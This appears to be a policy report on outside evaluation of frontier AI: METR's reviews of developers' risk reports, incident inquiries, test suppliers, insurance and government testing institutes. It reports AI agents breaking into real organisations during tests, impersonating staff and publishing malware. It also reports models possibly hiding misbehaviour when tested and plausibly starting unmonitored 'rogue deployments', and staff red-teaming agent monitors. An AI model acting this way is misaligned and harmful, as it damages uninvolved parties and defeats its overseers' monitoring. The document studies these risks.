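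A further difficulty is that better behaviour in tests of a finished model could mean either that the model is safer or that it is more deceptive. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which explanation is right.

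### Reviewing what companies say about themselves

In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before public release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. That October it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

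In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several steps in the argument were weak. Its main objection concerned Anthropic's tests of whether the model had harmful aims. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so they could have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

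A second review, published in May, shows in more detail what an outside reader can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

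METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the lowest answer available in Anthropic's staff survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at nearly zero would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and one table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to underrate the model.

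Five of the 16 employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them individually and then wrote that no participant believed the model had reached the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers could not have discovered from the public report. METR told Anthropic that the statement was inaccurate and expected a correction.

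METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its earlier randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. The same bias would make Anthropic's staff overrate Claude, which is the safer error. But it is still a reason not to base a safety case on their impressions, especially when the survey's wording may have led them to underrate it.

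METR's deeper objection was to Anthropic's threshold, which was whether Claude could replace researchers entirely. METR pointed out that a model could create the same dangers by speeding up AI progress enormously, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone was inadequate, but cited its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science. Relying on public use makes METR's agreement a weaker precedent for future release decisions, because that evidence does not exist before a system is released. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when the model had been on the market for about three months. An unfavourable verdict could have embarrassed Anthropic or led it to add safeguards, but it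 could not have affected the original release.

A third review, in November 2026, examined the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

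The estimate matters because Anthropic's policy treats a model as "highly capable" once automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's finding doesn't establish whether that has happened, since AI accounts for much but not all of the increase, and METR's staff disagreed on some points. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration, so outsiders cannot compare them with the threshold themselves.

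### Comparing four companies

Reviews of this kind start from an argument that the company has written. But for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR set the question and put it to four developers at once. The report is a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with some independence. METR examined what harm these agents could do, why they might do it and whether anyone would stop them.

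The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. Three years earlier, ARC Evals had found that, as far as it could tell, GPT-4 could not replicate itself. The findings concern different dangers, since an agent inside a company already has computers and doesn't need to rent a server. But they show that the concern had moved from a hypothetical future model to systems already in use.

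METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report. METR could not require any of them to change its practices.

METR has tested some of those practices by attacking them. In March 2026, a METR staff member finished three weeks of trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood employee. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. These findings are probably more useful to the companies than a horizon estimate, because an engineer can fix a specific weakness.

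### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR responded by proposing that companies systematically log such incidents and let outside researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

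OpenAI invited three researchers to examine what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They initially had two days on OpenAI's premises. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits and supplied many more records. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

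Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the result, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Most were far too long for a person to read in the time available, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers checked what they could.

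These AI assistants made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which could have made that agent's behaviour look better than it was.

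The researchers estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main channel of communication. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records in any important way, but could not rule it out. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, the accuracy of its separate report, and whether safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test would have prevented the attack.

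Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study" and quoted Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong or overconfident. That criticism is fair, but the researchers had made it themselves in their report, and reading everything manually would have taken far longer than six days. Their count of the agents that took part is more reliable than their explanation of why those agents did so, because they could trace messages to individual agents but often had to rely on an AI summary of an agent's reasoning.

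### Who controls publication

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

Other agreements gave the companies more power. For the review published in May 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

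A veto can have an effect even if nobody uses it, because readers see only the reviews that a company allowed and cannot tell whether there were others. METR has since obtained better terms at Anthropic, where six METR staff may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI has also agreed to an assessment, though a narrower one than METR had proposed.

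METR mostly writes its own standards for this work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with it on three subjects: what past incidents show about a model's aims, whether internal agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR has also advised developers on their safety policies. That gives it a good understanding of those policies, but an accountant who advised on a company's books would not normally audit them.

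### Money, access and staff

Donations provide most of METR's money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported for all of 2024. The size of the increase is hard to measure from these figures, because donors may pay commitments over several years.

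An earlier large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with RAND. METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small amount from the European AI Office for technical advice.

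METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, or donations that frontier AI companies' employees make or direct. A developer that dislikes a report therefore cannot punish METR by cancelling a contract. The policy is expensive for METR. Barnes, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and has to compete with the companies to hire them. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Even after its fundraising, METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

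People with the skills to evaluate frontier models often come from the companies that develop them. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, criticized METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. People also move in the other direction. Karnofsky worked with METR on the first safety policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. Such moves are a concern because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, even if the evaluator's employer takes no money from it.

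METR also depends on the companies for access to their models, much of it free. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing credits in the Hugging Face inquiry alone. METR could perhaps pay for its own computing now, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model that a developer refuses to share. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR has acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

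Wijk and colleagues give a rare description of how this affects a report. While drafting and negotiating redactions, they worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They write that the worry affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions.

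## Commercial test suppliers, certificates and insurance

Unlike METR, which takes no money from the companies it assesses, the Tel Aviv security-testing firm Irregular earns its revenue from them. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular says it has millions of dollars in annual revenue. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients. Irregular has also tested a Google model.

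Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well a model can break into them. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations on the model due for release and on at least one other for comparison, usually within 48 to 72 hours. SecureBio's biology tests had four business days, so Irregular has even less time. The developer pays for the tests and can hire another supplier next time.

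Investors value this business highly. In September 2025 Irregular raised $80 million at a reported valuation of $450 million. Even if its annual revenue were $9 million, the valuation would be 50 times that, so investors were paying mostly for expected growth. Vals AI, which compares how well models do professional work such as law and finance, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight to about 30 staff. Its investors appear to expect that companies will keep paying for independent comparisons, since each new model makes earlier comparisons out of date. But a bank choosing a model mainly wants to know which one does the work best, so the money it spends on testing won't necessarily fund tests of whether a model is dangerous.

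### How models reached real companies

In 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that Irregular had built or was running. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find hidden information by breaking into a made-up company. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. In one exercise, the made-up company shared its name with a real website, which some of the models attacked.

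Anthropic's incidents involved the same supplier, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names it as the partner in all three cases Anthropic first reported. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) also links to Irregular.

| Developer | What its models reached | When | How the developer learned | When it told the public |
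|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, plus the fourth case | January, and from April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July; fourth case in September |
| OpenAI | One website | Not stated | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside service | Early July | Irregular told it | 5 August, after a press report that day |
| Google | Three companies | May | Irregular told affected developers in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

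Anthropic found the fault, but it was looking only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. By then, models had been reaching the internet from these tests, at least occasionally, for about six months.

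The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. Irregular says it unintentionally left internet access on and missed the overlap between the two names through human error. In November Lahav said the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured, and he mentioned time pressure. Calling it a misunderstanding makes the customer partly responsible, which Anthropic accepts. It lists checks that either company could have made, such as confirming before the tests that the machines were offline.

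A check of that kind would have been far more effective than reading the records afterwards. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had reached real organisations. Someone who read the records of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring software is little help, because it flags most of what a model does in a hacking test, including the attacks the model is supposed to make.

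### What the supplier told the public

Once Irregular knew about the fault, it was in an awkward position because the public had an interest in a full count of the incidents, but each one involved a client's unreleased or recently released model. In early August a spokesperson declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected (The Record, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

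Irregular published its own account on 14 August, saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google, whose model had reached three companies in May, said nothing publicly for another five weeks. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or the statement was wrong. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped itself each time. Google did tell the three companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it notified authorities.

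Irregular also described the incidents as one issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. He also points out that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so outsiders could not check them. Irregular's post does say that the affected organisations had been told, though not by whom or when, so The Record goes too far in saying that Irregular left this out.

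These accidents in the test environment show that a supplier may let its customers decide when to disclose bad news. Without the press reports, the public might have learned about Meta's case later and never about Google's. The accidents don't show that Irregular's clients influenced its test results.

### Who was responsible for the tester

The accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular mention no licence, accreditation or outside safety standard that the test environment had to meet, nor do they mention AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators. The rules for running the tests seem to have come from each developer's agreement with Irregular, and Anthropic and Irregular had understood theirs differently.

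Politicians mostly questioned the developers. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter asking Meta about its safeguards and how it authorises tests with reduced protections, although Meta blamed its supplier for the fault. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained, in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that reporting such incidents is still voluntary for companies. He was talking about Hugging Face, but Google's delayed disclosure illustrates the same problem.

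The first organisations to suffer losses had never agreed to take part. One had several hundred rows of data exposed. In Meta's case, the model changed a website's database. In another of Anthropic's cases, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Claude had published. Anthropic says it is helping affected organisations repair the damage, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say in their accounts of the incidents who will pay for it. In August, none of the companies would tell The Record whether any victims were considering legal action.

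SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes contract terms to address part of this. A supplier would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment and whether it had internet access. If it later found a serious fault, even during another customer's test, it would have to tell every customer whose runs had used the faulty setup. Customers could also ask it to trace their past runs. Such a contract would have helped Irregular's clients learn of the problem, but the organisations their models attacked would not be parties to it and could not enforce it.

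The companies have since changed some of their own rules:

- **Irregular** says it is reviewing more test records by hand and has set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It plans to agree each test's setup with customers in writing and to recheck made-up names before each run. In August it promised a white paper on safe testing, but by early November it had not announced a date.
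- **Anthropic** plans to monitor test records continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review with METR.
- **OpenAI** said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and when a tester must stop or report an incident (OpenAI (2026)).
- **The UK's AI Security Institute**, which had a separate accident of its own, paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, as described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

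Each of these rules binds only the organisation that set it. In October, AI agents in a test involving another supplier, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. But three more such events within three months of the first disclosures suggest that publicity alone had not spread safer practice to every tester.

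### From a test to an insurance premium

Insurance might create a stronger incentive, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has built its business on this idea. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that businesses use or sell, such as one that answers customers' calls. The standard covers areas including security, privacy and reliability, and a company that meets it can use the certificate when it seeks insurance.

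To certify an AI agent, an outside auditor first checks that the company has the controls the standard requires, such as limits on which records the agent can open. Testers then try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking a customer's details or inventing a refund policy. If the company fixes what they find, it receives a certificate that lasts a year, with new rounds of testing during that time because agents and attacks both change. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent, up to what amount, and at what premium.

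Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The insurer would pay an average of $100,000 a year (0.02 × $5 million), and might charge $140,000 to cover its costs and make a profit. Now suppose the auditor missed a weakness and the real chance is 4%. The insurer's average payments rise to $200,000, and it loses $60,000 a year on the policy before paying staff. It would willingly spend $20,000 on a better audit. An auditor paid a fixed fee by the agent's maker has no such motive, because the fee is the same whether or not the audit is right.

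The insurer wants an accurate audit rather than a harsh one. If it wrongly put the chance at 4%, it would have to charge more than $200,000, and the customer could find a cheaper policy elsewhere. This incentive is an advantage over auditors who want to please the client or look tough.

The argument depends on who pays the claims. A firm that arranges policies for a commission, while another insurer carries the risk, gains from selling more of them and may lose little when an audit is wrong. The same is true of a firm that earns fees from certificates. Many companies may want a certificate mainly to reassure their customers. If those customers don't also ask for insurance, no insurer stands to lose money if the certificate is wrong, and the auditor is in the same position as a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates.

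### Losses too large to insure

Insurers learn from claims, which works well when losses are frequent and moderate. If losses are rare, an insurer can rely on a bad audit for years without finding out. Suppose an auditor puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of no disaster in ten years is still about 90% (0.99¹⁰). During such a decade, the insurer would probably look well run, and a competitor that had estimated the risk correctly would look too expensive.

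Insurers also have too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than they can pay. Imagine a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and an insurer that has $1 billion to pay claims. The expected damage to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than about $1 million a year on audits to prevent the disaster, even though society would gain from spending up to 100 times as much. If the disaster killed most people, there might be nobody left to file a claim, and the insurer would have even less financial reason to prevent it.

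AI also makes it harder to spread risk. An insurer that covers 1,000 agents, each with a 2% annual chance of a loss, expects about 20 claims a year if the agents fail independently. But if all 1,000 run on the same model and fail for the same reason, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The Irregular accidents showed this on a small scale: one supplier's mistake affected four competing developers, so an insurer that covered all four would not have spread its risk.

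A government could cover the largest losses. The United States, for example, limits by law what the operator of a nuclear plant must pay after an accident. But a company that knows somebody else will pay has less reason to buy a thorough audit. The government would then have to require audits itself, rather than rely on the insurer's private interest in accuracy.

AIUC-1 is also designed for different risks from those in frontier safety policies. A business agent has a defined job, and when it fails, a customer can usually show what the failure cost. The worst dangers of a frontier model may come from someone who steals its weights, or from agents its developer uses internally before release. An auditor checking a call-centre agent would not normally see how the underlying model was trained or how well its developer guards it, so a company could hold a good certificate for an agent built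 on a dangerous model.

Insurance is better suited to accidents like Irregular's. Stolen credentials and a damaged database are ordinary losses that insurers already know how to price. An insurer could refuse to pay a test supplier's claim unless someone had checked before each run that the machines were offline, and writing that condition carelessly could cost the insurer money. Developers could create demand for this insurance by refusing to hire testers without it.

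## The UK and US government institutes

The UK and US governments each have an institute that tests frontier models without charging the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its US counterpart was also called a "safety institute" until that year, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If Karnofsky was right that governments would hire from a private safety industry and copy its frameworks, the first evidence should appear at these two institutes.

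### Where the people and methods came from

Events happened in a different order from the one he predicted. The British government announced the taskforce that became its institute in April 2023, when there was hardly an industry to hire from. ARC Evals had become known for its test of GPT-4 a month earlier, and Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy five months later.

The taskforce still turned to the few people doing this work. It made ARC Evals a partner that summer and put Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, on its advisory board. In April 2024 the US institute appointed Christiano head of AI safety. Other senior staff came from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, who leads research at the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

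Karnofsky was therefore right that governments would hire outside experts, but many of those experts had gained their expertise at the companies they would now be testing. This would have been hard to avoid, because most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

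The institutes also built tools that private industry lacked. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for testing models, and the non-profit METR later moved its time-horizon tests onto it.

Both institutes measure what a model can do and leave the developer to decide what to do about it. Neither took over the central part of a frontier safety policy, which is the rule that a given capability requires a given safeguard.

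### How a pre-release test works

The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

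*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, describes how developers that have signed agreements supply models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers assess a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. If a model with all its safeguards refuses to help with a weapon, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who found a way around them.

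Specialists from other parts of the government may take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified settings. This is an advantage over private evaluators, who would struggle to judge an answer about weapons if the facts needed to check it are secret. The developer gets the results as feedback for "voluntary product improvements", and the government learns what the models can do and how American models compare with foreign ones.

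The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The developer may also release a model despite a bad test result.

The British institute works on similar terms. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, and it has often published what it found.

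### A network attack in 32 steps

In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. To take over the simulated company network, the model had to complete a chain of 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. A single exercise of this kind avoids the problem of combining scores from separate tasks, because the model has to use what it gained at one step to attempt the next.

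Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones averaged about 18.

If every step were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing all 32 would require a success rate of about 96% per step (0.96³² ≈ 0.3). The model was therefore reliable at most of the attack's steps. But with only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have produced this result, so a second model that succeeded five times out of ten would not clearly be better.

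The simulated company also had nobody defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could sometimes take over a weakly defended network by itself, which matters a lot to small organisations. It is much weaker evidence that the model could take over the network of a bank with a security team on duty at night.

### The American centre loses its voice

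The Commerce Department renamed the US institute in June 2025 and called the new body "pro-innovation, pro-science". The institute's mission had been to identify, measure and mitigate the risks of advanced AI, but it now serves as the industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and research. Hatheway objects that a point of contact is not an independent evaluator, and that the new body concentrates on national security and leaves out matters such as privacy.

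Her criticism is partly right. Taxpayers fund the centre, so it does not depend on developers for money, but, like METR, it needs their consent to see an unreleased model.

The US centre has also had trouble staying independent of its government. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

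CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Outsiders cannot tell which view is right while the centre publishes nothing.

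### Federal vetting by invitation

In early May 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a plan to vet models before release. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a version of the order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, describes that version as scaled back.

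The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which models belong to it, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered;
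- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a licence or permit. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline.

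As in a frontier safety policy, a capability threshold determines what happens next, but here crossing it triggers only an invitation to let the government examine the model. The maximum of 30 days is reasonable, since it contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, but a developer could offer less.

The Congressional Research Service says the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the secret criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. So the government can act forcefully, but it does so outside the testing framework and without a published rule that would let developers predict when.

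The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. However, they already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, which is a milder conflict of interest than the one the proposal would remove.

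### Who gets to test first

American vetting has made Britain's position less secure. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The stated purpose was to secure American systems before allies got access.

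Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying only certain US organisations could use it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was one of two times in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

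In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports his admission that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

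The British institute is much better funded than the American one and publishes more, yet a request from a foreign government put its access to models in doubt. A law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce before release, when a model exists only on American computers.

### Tests in place of standards

Even a well-run test does not establish how much danger is acceptable. Mythos Preview took over the simulated network three times in ten, but neither the test nor any public standard sets the success rate at which Anthropic should hold a model back.

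Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that governments and companies treat evaluations as if they were standards. The paper uses NIST's definition of a documentary standard, which is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process that subject experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In other industries, an evaluation checks whether a product meets an existing standard, but in AI the evaluation comes first and people then talk about it as though the agreement already existed.

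They see two main harms. With many tests and little agreement about which are appropriate, a company can choose those that suit it. Also, whoever writes a test begins to look like an authority on its subject. A company that publishes a test of child safety or election misinformation appears to be an expert in that field, although specialists and the people affected may have had no part in deciding what counts as harm. That decision is political, but a leaderboard score hides this. Their examples include the US institute, which put "standards" in its name in 2025 while making evaluations central to its work.

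One reply is that formal agreement takes too long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and asked for funding to develop it so that later standards would be meaningful. Abdu and Jacobs think this kind of argument helps to delay regulation while keeping the industry's experts at the centre. Both views can be right, because a premature standard could fix a bad test in place for years, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to warn of that risk.

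Formal standards can have the same faults. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that large companies have pushed for complicated standards to keep out competitors, and that since about the 1980s small groups of firms have written standards without consulting anyone else. They do not expect making evaluations more like standards to settle the politics. They ask that standards come before evaluations and that the public have a say in both.

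By that measure, the NSA's classified benchmark is a step backwards, since the public cannot read or dispute it. The test questions have to stay secret, but the government could still publish the level of danger it considers unacceptable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is closer to what Abdu and Jacobs want. It invites comments until 22 February on draft guidance about measuring how far AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The guidance does not set a limit, but outsiders can at least object to it before it is final.

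### Britain's plans for an assurance profession

Besides running its institute, the British government wants to develop a private profession that checks AI systems for paying clients. In a roadmap published in September 2025, it proposed to convene a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, as a basis for certifying practitioners later. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan covers all kinds of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and frontier models are a small part of it.

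Two months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American Center for Democracy and Technology had examined whether such a profession was feasible. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them.

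A government might certify that individual auditors are competent, usually after training and an exam, or accredit the organisations that employ them, as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service already does for testers in other fields. Certifying people would not have prevented the rushed tests of 2026, because a firm could employ ten certified auditors and still give them three days for a job that needs twenty.

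Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since auditing a bank's lending software requires different knowledge from auditing a social media feed. Some interviewees also warned that standards can narrow an audit, because the auditor checks only what the standard lists.

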